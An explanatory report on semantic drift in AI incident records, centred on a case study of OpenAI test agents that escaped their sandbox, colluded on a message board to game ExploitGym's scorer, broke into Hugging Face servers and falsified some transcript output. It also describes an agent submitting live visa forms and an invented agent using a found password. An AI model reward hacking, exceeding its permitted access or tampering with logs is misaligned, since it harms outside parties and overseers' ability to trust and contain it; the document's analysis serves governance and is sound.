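# How records of AI behaviour change meaning between developers, deployers and regulators

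## How a record travels and how its meaning can change

Companies that build AI systems, companies that use them, regulators and public databases all keep written accounts of what those systems do. These accounts include engineers' reports on failures, published descriptions of new models, forms for government offices, entries in public lists of harms, and computer logs of every step taken by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running programs or filling in web pages). A record is any such account that one organisation passes to another.

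People in each organisation read a record with their own vocabulary and for their own purpose, so words such as "incident" or "rare" can change meaning, and so can numbers. This is semantic drift, a change in what people take a term or record to mean as it moves between organisations or over time. It matters most to outsiders such as regulators and customers, because they seldom see an AI system misbehave and have to rely on somebody else's account.

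Several such accounts reached the public in 2026. Hoefer (2026) describes one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the real form instead. It sent a total of 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode. Some laws now require reports of certain events, but much reporting remains voluntary. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

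### One event, six records

An invented case shows how a record can travel. A developer tests an agent on matching invoices to orders in a practice copy of an accounting system. For these tests, the engineers have switched off the step that requires the agent to ask a person before it uses a new password. In three of 400 runs, the practice copy returns an error, and the agent finds a password in a shared folder, logs in to a supplier's live accounts and changes entries there. It changes 14 entries in total. A clerk at the supplier notices and reverses the changes that afternoon, and no money moves.

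The first record is the **log**, which holds the 14 commands with their times, the error that preceded them, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the text the model produced as it worked. Engineers need all of this to reconstruct the sequence and find a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the evidence for such work into activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. People outside the developer and the deployer (the organisation that puts a model to use) often have no access to this evidence, so they leave it out of their reports. Some of it, such as users' prompts, is sensitive, so a company has a fair reason to withhold it. The log also has gaps. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.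 In the invented case, the first person to see the damage works for the supplier, and their account is in another company's email.

An engineer then writes an **internal report** for managers, who need a cause and a severity to decide whether to fix the model, delay it or tell anyone. The report reads: "Three scope violations, severity 2 of 4. Agent used a password outside its permissions. Confirmation step off." The engineer counts runs, so the 14 commands have become three violations. The engineer has also settled on an explanation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, explains that the cause can be hard to identify because a harmless tool may cause an incident when hostile text has hijacked the agent that calls it, and an agent may faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a user authorised to give it. The internal report no longer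 shows whether or how the engineer ruled out these possibilities.

Some weeks later the developer publishes a **system card**, a description of the model and the product around it, including tests, limits and risks. Customers and outside researchers want to compare the model with its predecessor and its rivals, and a rate is more useful for that than a story. The card reads: "In under 1% of test runs, the model acted beyond the scope of its task." Three runs in 400 is 0.75%, so the sentence is accurate, but it omits the supplier, the live accounts and the missing confirmation step.

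A hospital group buys the model, and its compliance officer opens a **risk file**. The officer needs to know what could go wrong on the hospital's own systems and how to guard against it, and enters: "Model may exceed task scope. Likelihood: low. Control: access limits." This entry turns a record of what happened in tests into a forecast and replaces the measured rate with the word "low". The forecast could be wrong in either direction. The hospital keeps the confirmation step on, which may make the behaviour much rarer than it was in the tests. But it also runs the agent 2,000 times a day, and at 0.75% that would mean 15 cases daily. It is unclear who should have passed on the missing detail. The US standards agency NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) leaves the division of responsibilities among developers,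 deployers and users to future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term US agencies now use.)

The official who reads the **regulator's form** has the narrower task of deciding whether the law requires action. The form has boxes for the date, the kind of harm, the number of people hurt and the remedy. It has no box for the password in the shared folder, or for the agent having done the same thing in three separate runs. Because nobody was hurt, the developer may not have to file a report, depending on the jurisdiction. If it files none, the official cannot tell whether an event fell below the reporting threshold or no event occurred.

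The **public database** relies on press reports instead. The supplier talks to a trade paper, two more papers report the story, and the database's editors group the three articles under one entry titled "AI agent reportedly altered supplier's live accounts." Researchers use such entries to find and count similar cases. Unlike the system card, this entry names the supplier, but it omits the rate that the card gave. A later record can therefore restore some details while losing others. Someone with both documents would know more than someone with only one, provided they realised that both described the same event.

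US agencies have started to advise developers on parts of this route. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. One covers collecting and keeping evidence, and the last three are coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. A developer that follows those three will write about a single event for at least three audiences.

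### Label, definition and coverage

Separating the parts of a term's meaning helps show what went wrong at each step. In *Concept drift and how to identify it*, Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011) distinguish a term's label (the word itself), its intension (its definition, or the stated conditions for using it) and its extension (its coverage, or the actual things it picks out). They drew these distinctions for the structured vocabularies that libraries, hospitals and websites use to index their data.

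The running example is the European Union. Its label changed from "European Community" to "European Union". Its definition changed from a union based on economic treaties to one that was also political. The coverage of "EU country" grew from six founding members to 25 and then, between 2006 and 2007, to 27. Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. For example, the Union kept its name when two countries joined in 2007.

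Wang and colleagues also suggest measuring how stable a term's coverage is by dividing the number of new members by the number of old ones. The EU had 25 member countries in 2006 and gained two in 2007, so the ratio is 2/25, or 0.08. If a regulator with 40 incidents on file widened its definition to include close calls, and this added 60 more, the ratio would be 60/40, or 1.5. A chart of the totals would show a surge even though the behaviour of AI systems had not changed.

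When a term's meaning changes, the term may still refer to the same concept in altered form, or it may refer to a new concept that has replaced a similar old one. A regulator that keeps incident statistics has to choose how to record the change. It can treat the concept as the same and continue a single series with the break marked, or treat it as new, close the old series and start another. Either approach works if readers know which one the regulator chose.

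The account has limits as a guide to AI records. It was tried on four vocabularies, and experts in the field confirmed that some of the results were useful for three of them, but this was not presented as a formal evaluation. The account also concerns change over time. Label, definition and coverage work just as well for comparing two organisations on the same day, but the ratio would then measure disagreement rather than drift.

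### Five kinds of change

The three parts separate five changes that people tend to lump together as "inconsistent reporting".

| Change | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same label, different definition | Definition, and usually coverage | The developer's "incident" includes failed attempts; the supplier's requires a loss of money. |
| Different labels for one thing | Label only | The developer's "scope violation" is "unauthorised access" on the regulator's form. |
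| Lost qualifier | A condition on the statement | "Exceeded its task in tests with confirmation off" becomes "may exceed its task". |
| Moved threshold | One value in the definition, and so the coverage | The supplier calls a loss "major" from €1,000, its insurer from €100,000. |
| Changed unit of counting | How coverage divides into items | The same event is 14 commands, three runs or one database entry. |

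Using different labels for the same events does the least damage, because a list of equivalent terms fixes the problem, and there are formal methods for drawing one up. It is more dangerous when two organisations use the same label but define it differently, because nothing prompts the reader to check. The hospital's officer who reads "no incidents" in a developer's letter has no reason to ask what the developer counts as an incident.

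A record can also gain qualifiers as it travels. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms and near harms, states in the title of Incident 1697 that a former police officer "reportedly" used a licence-plate reader system to track people. Yet the headline of the report listed beneath it refers to a guilty plea to illegally accessing police databases. The editors' caution is a sensible general habit, but a researcher who took "reportedly" as a sign of doubt would underrate the evidence in this case.

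Reporting thresholds determine whether a record exists. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes a real case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the event fell short of the state's mandatory reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities of it.

Anthropic's visa episode could be counted as one incident, two (one for each month) or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list several counting questions as unsolved: when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread over many deployments. Until these are settled, a total means little unless it comes with a definition of what counts as one incident.

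### Incident, hazard and near miss

"Incident" is the word that most needs a fixed point. The nearest thing to one comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which reviewed more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws before it proposed its own wording. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They list four kinds:

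- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition as an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident instead of having led to harm. Hazards include cases where harm might have happened and cases where it still might.

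The OECD therefore classes a near miss, an event that almost caused harm, as a hazard and not an incident. Its *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* describes an initial ranking that ran from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident. The experts later merged the first two because they saw no objective way to say when a hazard had come close enough to harm. That reason is sound, but poor training data can also be a hazard, so the merged category mixes events that nearly caused harm with conditions that may last for years. A count of hazards will therefore not show how often agents come close to causing damage. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

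Other bodies define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database counts an alleged "near harm event" as an incident. A guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which the OECD quotes, uses "incident" as the broad term for both accidents, which caused harm, and near misses, which did not. In civil aviation, an incident is an occurrence *other than* an accident that affects or could affect safety. EU law on medical devices counts any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, even if nobody is injured. The hospital in the invented case may well use this last definition already, in which case its staff will apply it when they read a developer's report.

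The supplier's 14 altered entries are hard to classify under the OECD's definitions. The alterations happened in testing, but they can still count because the definition covers development as well as use. Perset and Aranda count financial harm to organisations as harm to property, and they set no minimum for an ordinary incident, only a higher bar for a "serious" one. The event is an incident if the clerk's lost afternoon is a financial harm, but a hazard if the quick reversal means that no harm occurred. Two careful people could classify it differently without misreading the text, and the OECD leaves each jurisdiction to choose which incidents and hazards to address.

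### Taxonomies, schemas and ontologies

Definitions settle what gets into a collection. Three further tools organise what is inside it, and each can shift meaning in its own way.

A *taxonomy* is a set of categories for sorting things, such as by cause or type of harm. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of how classification systems work in practice, Bowker and Star (1999) say an ideal system applies consistent principles, has categories that do not overlap, and covers everything in its field. They found no working system with all three properties. Their main example, the International Classification of Diseases, uses at least four sorting principles at once and is revised about every ten years. British mortality figures for 1650 list 696 deaths from being "aged" and nine from "grief", and nobody can match those figures neatly to modern ones. AI changes faster than medicine did. Sidhu and colleagues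 observe that a taxonomy of AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Regular revision would fix that but disrupt comparisons with earlier years.

A *schema* lists the fields that a record must contain and the values that each may take. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set one out for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They gathered 88 possible items from four existing sources and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. Information that has no field is likely to be lost. In the invented case, a field for "safeguards switched off at the time" would have carried the most important fact to the hospital. But a field doesn't guarantee a shared meaning, because two people can both enter "severity 2" with different scales in mind.

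An *ontology* states the concepts of a field and the relations between them in a form that a computer can process. The OECD's terms would convert into a small one without much trouble:

AI disasters ⊂ serious AI incidents ⊂ AI incidents

near misses ⊂ AI hazards

The symbol ⊂ means that everything in the first group also belongs to the second, so a program could infer that an entry marked "disaster" belongs in a search for incidents. Anyone writing an ontology also has to settle questions that prose can leave open, such as whether incidents and hazards may overlap. The altered accounts took up some of the supplier's time and could plausibly have led to wrong payments as well, so they might count as an incident, a hazard or both.

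### When a loose meaning is enough

Research on how scientists cooperate gives some reason to hesitate before concluding that everyone should adopt one definition and one form. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, where amateur naturalists, trappers, university administrators and professional biologists built up a collection. Amateurs saw a specimen as part of a hobby and a piece of California worth preserving, while the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, saw it as evidence about how the environment limits a species' range. They did not need to agree on a theory, and the paper concludes that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

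*Boundary objects* connected these groups. They are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Groups use them loosely when working together and more strictly in their own work. The paper describes four types, and each probably has a counterpart among AI records. A *repository* is an indexed store that everyone can draw on, such as an incident database. An *ideal type* is a usefully vague concept like "species", and "incident" often works the same way. Objects with *coincident boundaries* share an outline but differ in content, as when a developer and a hospital each keep a file on the same model version. The fourth type is the *standardised form*.

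Grinnell's forms worked because they standardised method without standardising theory. Collectors noted the habitat and the time of capture in a set format, and biologists interpreted the records later. A similar approach might suit AI. Developers, deployers and regulators would agree on which facts to record, such as the time, the agent's permissions, the tools it used and the safeguards in force, and each reader would apply their own label afterwards. One museum's experience cannot prove that this would work for regulators. Star and Griesemer also see the deletion of local uncertainties as an advantage of standard forms, but in a safety investigation, people may need to know about a local uncertainty, such as why the password was in a shared folder.

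Vagueness alone does not make a record a boundary object. In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star later objected that readers had focused on flexible interpretation and neglected the rest of the concept, which includes the working arrangements around an object and the movement between its loose and tailored uses. The system card's sentence about acting "beyond the scope of its task" falls short by that standard. It is loose enough for anyone to use, but the hospital cannot trace it back to the details.

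Sidhu and colleagues draw a distinction that helps decide which differences need fixing. Several taxonomies can coexist and even be useful, because people use a list of causes and a list of harms to answer different questions. Conflicting definitions across jurisdictions cause friction, because a definition determines who owes what to whom. Their distinction can be extended to totals, since two databases can define "incident" differently without causing a problem until someone adds their figures together.

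Bowker and Star say the idea best fits parties that are cooperative and relatively equal, and that force and deception follow a different pattern. The parties to an AI record are often neither equal nor wholly cooperative. A developer that may face a fine has a reason to read "incident" narrowly, and it also holds the log that anyone else would need to check that reading.

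## One event in several records: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Each company had logs of part of the event. Hugging Face could see commands running on its machines but did not know who had sent them. OpenAI had the agents' instructions and written reasoning but did not realise until a week after the break-in that another company's servers were involved.

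### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working break-in. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The test involved a research model that OpenAI used only internally and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

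Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving notes for one another on an internal OpenAI service. The notes grew into a message board where agents traded ways to cheat. Agents also got out of the test environment and onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the worker units that process data for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

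### The accounts side by side

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before the company knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first disclosure on 21 July and added to it a week later. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the state's chief legal officer, wrote to OpenAI as part of a coalition of 15 states.

Two longer reports followed on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

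| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | Iowa Attorney General and coalition, 4 August | OpenAI, 26 August | METR, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the event | "Intrusion" | "Security incident during model evaluation" | "Hacking intrusion" | "Computer network exploitation" | "Hacking incident" |
| Actor | An unknown attacker's agent system | "A combination of OpenAI models" | "OpenAI's agent" | Agents running two models | Agents running two models |
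| What it counts | More than 17,000 recorded events | Four outside accounts (added 28 July) | One agent | 41 worker units, 14 credentials, four repositories | About 1,200 agents communicating, about 700 in the attack |
| Motive or cause | Not known | Finding test solutions | OpenAI's failure to ensure safety | Finding test solutions | Mainly learning how the test was scored |
| Dates | "A weekend" | None for the intrusion | July | 20 April to 20 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
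| Evidence | Its own server logs | Preliminary internal findings | Press reports, among other sources | Logs, transcripts, reviews of past training | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews |

The records differ in names, actors and counts mostly because each organisation used its own vocabulary, dividing the same activity into the units it could see or act on. The dates differ mostly because they were recorded for different purposes. OpenAI and METR have a factual disagreement about motive, and they may also disagree about whether the agents altered OpenAI's logs.

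### One agent, two models or 700 agents

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. In the passages skybrian posted to a discussion site as *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company still describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". By then Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. METR, looking at the same break-in from OpenAI's side, counts each run of a model as a separate agent and arrives at about 700 agents.

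Both counts are correct, but readers could infer different problems from them. Someone who read only Hugging Face's account might look for a fault in one system. METR found that hundreds of separately started runs, with many different tasks, joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined quickly. This points to a tendency of the model, which fixing one run would not remove.

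A reader who had only METR's figures could make the opposite mistake and overestimate how often the agents misbehaved. In those figures, 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack, but all 1,200 had already found the message board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000 or more, the share that joined was 3.5% or less. Even that would be a rough figure, since the agents ran on different models and had different amounts of time to work. OpenAI withheld some of the exact quantities as commercially sensitive, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate properly.

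The two accounts can't be reliably combined to estimate how many actions each agent took. Dividing Hugging Face's 17,600 actions by METR's 700 agents gives about 25 per agent, but Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, and METR included agents that may have taken part only briefly.

Hugging Face also gave different counts within its first post: "many thousands" of actions, then "tens of thousands", then a log of more than 17,000 events. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated "tens of thousands", the largest of the three.

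The two August reports also differ on the number of broken tasks. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Since the unsolved share is smaller than the supposedly impossible share, either the creators' estimate is too high or agents have solved some of the "impossible" tasks by a route the test was not meant to allow.

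The attorneys general can take a company to court but not a model, so their accounts present OpenAI as the actor. In a press release, the Iowa Attorney General wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model and "let its powerful tool infiltrate" other networks. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* uses the milder verb "released". In the AI industry, releasing a model means making it available to customers, which OpenAI had never planned to do with the research model. Someone who read only the Pennsylvania statement could easily conclude that the model behind most of the break-in was a product on the market.

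### When it began and who noticed

The event has several possible starting points. OpenAI's technical report records an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, during a training run. On 26 May, other agents used six such credentials and created a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the late-May activity to the July break-in. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts early on 9 July. METR dates the attack itself from 11 July, when agents first got Hugging Face's servers to return data that should have stayed private.

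Each of these dates is defensible for a different purpose. Someone studying how the behaviour developed needs the date when somebody else's credential was first used, while a company cleaning up its servers needs to know when the intruder arrived. But a database editor who took the earliest date from one account and the latest from another would record an attack lasting more than two months.

OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation at 26 June to 13 July, but METR explains that nearly all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI "defined as in-scope". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same dates for what OpenAI asked METR to examine. Agents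 had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service on 26 June, so a reader of either summary would think OpenAI had kept that day out of the investigation. Greenblatt was one of the investigators, so even someone who helped to write a record can drop a qualifier when shortening it.

The closing date also leaves out an incident on 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR's agreed scope excluded this incident, and OpenAI treats it as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Someone relying on METR's dates alone might assume that the incidents ended when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

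OpenAI's first disclosure is easy to misread on who discovered the break-in at Hugging Face. Directly after describing the break-in, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader would naturally take "this" to include the break-in. The statement was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. When the alert went off, nobody at OpenAI knew of a connection to Hugging Face, which had found and stopped the intrusion several days earlier.

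OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert came on 5 July, after the internal service had failed. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July. Its technical report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time, and that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident or security incident. That seems a fair diagnosis, since staff had recorded the behaviour but had no agreed category that would have made it urgent.

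Hugging Face's public post gave OpenAI no reason to suspect its own tests either. Hugging Face wrote about an "attacker" and guessed that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted one that anybody could download. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the post appeared, it did so as a customer worried about its own data.

The companies made the link by matching details. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.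 The companies did not need to agree on what to call the event, because they could check directly whether the credentials matched. If they had been able to compare such details on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner.

### What the agents were after

In its first disclosure, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its technical report keeps that explanation and classifies the behaviour as *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task as designed. On this view, the agents went to Hugging Face to steal answers. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the automatic system that decides whether an agent has passed.

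METR's best evidence is the order of events. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read a transcript of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, an idea they got from the paper describing ExploitGym. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they looked for clues about how to fool the check they expected.

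METR also used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 showed both interests. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

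OpenAI and METR therefore disagree less than it first appears. Each names a motive that most of the agents expressed, and they differ over which was more important. If an incident form had room for only one motive, their entries would contradict each other.

The percentages are less reliable than the order of events. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the sorting, and METR had no time to check it in detail. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. On balance, METR's explanation is better supported, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. If it is right, keeping the answers off the internet would probably not have prevented this attack.

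In METR's report, an agent's motive is closer to a summary of what the agent wrote before it acted and what it did afterwards than to a claim that it wants things as a person does. Such a summary can be wrong, but it can be tested. An agent looking for answers should stop searching once it has one, and an agent looking for the scorer should stop searching a place that holds no information about scoring. One of the main coordinating agents did seem to drop the Hugging Face work after others failed to find any link to the test, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

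The evidence of motive is weaker for agents that gave no clear reason. METR reports that many could not explain how the break-in would help them and instead expressed a general hope of finding something useful for the group. For these agents, the word "motive" may suggest more of a plan than there was.

"Reward hacking" can also describe how training produced a behaviour, as well as what an agent was aiming for in the moment. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that similar shortcuts had earned rewards, and that some had become more common as training went on. This helps explain how the tendency arose, a question outside METR's agreed scope. An explanation based on the agent's aim and one based on its training can both be true. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to cover both the "motives"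 behind such behaviour and their origins in training. A record with separate fields for motives and training origins would be easier to compare with others.

### Words that carry a judgement

ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports that OpenAI revealed its models "escaped testing environments". OpenAI's post described models that gained internet access and did not use the verb "escape", though the letter from the 15 states does. The word is reasonable for agents that got past controls meant to contain them, but it may lead readers to think a copy of the model was running elsewhere on the internet. In these accounts, the agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and sent commands to machines elsewhere. When a large share of the runs ended early on 12 July, activity fell sharply. A copy running elsewhere would have been much harder to stop.

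Security specialists use "attack" for a technique, whoever carries it out and for whatever reason. Other readers tend to hear hostility, and Hugging Face's first account encouraged that reading by also referring to an "adversary". Willison called the event an "accidental attack". It was accidental in that OpenAI did not intend it, but the agents' conduct is harder to describe that way, because METR found that they often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the task and then carried on. A record could avoid the confusion by stating separately what the company intended, what it instructed the agents to do and what they did.

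OpenAI's phrase "during model evaluation" accurately describes where the agents started, but Hugging Face's live service was never part of the test. The California broadcaster KQED points out that the models had instructions to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. A risk officer who sets aside "evaluation" incidents, assuming they happen only in laboratories, would miss this one even though it had a real victim.

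OpenAI stresses that its commercial products have safeguards that these agents lacked. Its technical report says that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the setup and instructions used in ChatGPT. A later passage gives what appears to be the same result for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as a drop to under 1% "relative to baseline", and calls the experiments preliminary. The first passage omits that caution, and the second could be misread as saying that the behaviour occurs in under 1% of runs. A hospital or a bank can't tell from the percentage how often the behaviour would occur unless it knows the original rate, since a hundredfold drop would leave 0.5% if that rate were 50% and 0.05% if it were 5%.

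**Warning shot.** One of the METR report's investigators called the event "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and made clear that this was not the view of an employer or of fellow investigators. The phrase expresses a forecast that something worse may follow. That may well be right, but no log of the July event can confirm it. A literal warning shot is deliberate and meant to miss, whereas nobody at OpenAI intended this event, and the agents took private data and code. A database editor who took the phrase literally might also file the event as a near miss, even though harm had already occurred.

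The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) uses the phrase "massive artificial intelligence data breach" in its headline. Many people would take that to mean the loss of a large number of customers' personal details. Hugging Face's first account reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and some credentials, and the company had not yet finished checking whether customer data was affected. The word "massive" describes the number of agents better than the amount of data the company had reported.

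SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes the unsanctioned cooperation in METR's account as collusion. This is closer to the evidence, because most of the board's activity concerned cheating. But the headline applies the word to all 1,200 agents, and many messages in the first hours were about solving tasks properly.

### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and METR had been in contact for weeks when they both published on 26 August, and OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance. Publishing together let readers compare the two accounts immediately, but the companies' units still did not match, the question of motive remained unsettled, and neither OpenAI nor METR had a chance to address one apparent conflict.

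METR and OpenAI give conflicting accounts of the logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, in which agents had replaced a command's true output with false output. The cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read. But OpenAI supplied those transcripts, and it does not make clear which logs it means. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably trust every transcript.

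The terms of the investigation affected what METR could report. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with METR and could remove any information that was not already public. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. A reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

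Access to more of the evidence improved METR's account. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected for contact with the message board, and METR checked that it now had most of the relevant activity. Until then, the investigators had mistaken "PHASEONE", one of the most common names on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, when it was the name of an agent.

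## The legal definitions that decide what must be reported

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, while California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU's AI Act requires a report of a "serious incident", and California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable ones), requires a report of a "critical safety incident". Each definition lists four conditions, and an event has to meet only one of them.

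In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois will take effect at the start of 2027.

### The EU's four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is "serious" if it results, directly or indirectly, in any of these:

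- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an ordinary AI incident, with higher thresholds for most of the harms. Disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible, so a blackout that engineers fix within a day might not count. The part on fundamental rights has no such requirement, so one unlawful rejection of a job applicant could be enough.

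All four parts of the definition require harm that has already happened, which leaves out near misses. They also rely on the word "incident", which neither the EU nor the US state laws define, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

EU law on medical devices defines "serious incident" differently from the AI Act. Its definition includes an event that *might have led* to a patient's death or a serious deterioration in their health. If a doctor catches a dangerous error by an AI diagnostic tool before it harms the patient, the event can be a serious incident under the device rules but not under the AI Act.

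In 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance for providers of high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or as safety parts of regulated products. For property damage, the draft lists as factors the significance of what was damaged and whether the damage is permanent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). For environmental damage, it refers to existing EU directives. These factors help, but a company still has to decide how much damage is serious.

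### From a hospital to a regulator

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The system ranks a patient too low, and the patient dies. Once the hospital, as the deployer, identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider (the company that put the system on the market), then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (a national regulator that checks products on sale). If the hospital can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

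Article 73 of the Act requires the provider to report to that national authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 10 days to report a death, 15 days for most other harms, and two days for a "widespread infringement" or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Freshfields describes a widespread infringement as a cross-border breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests.

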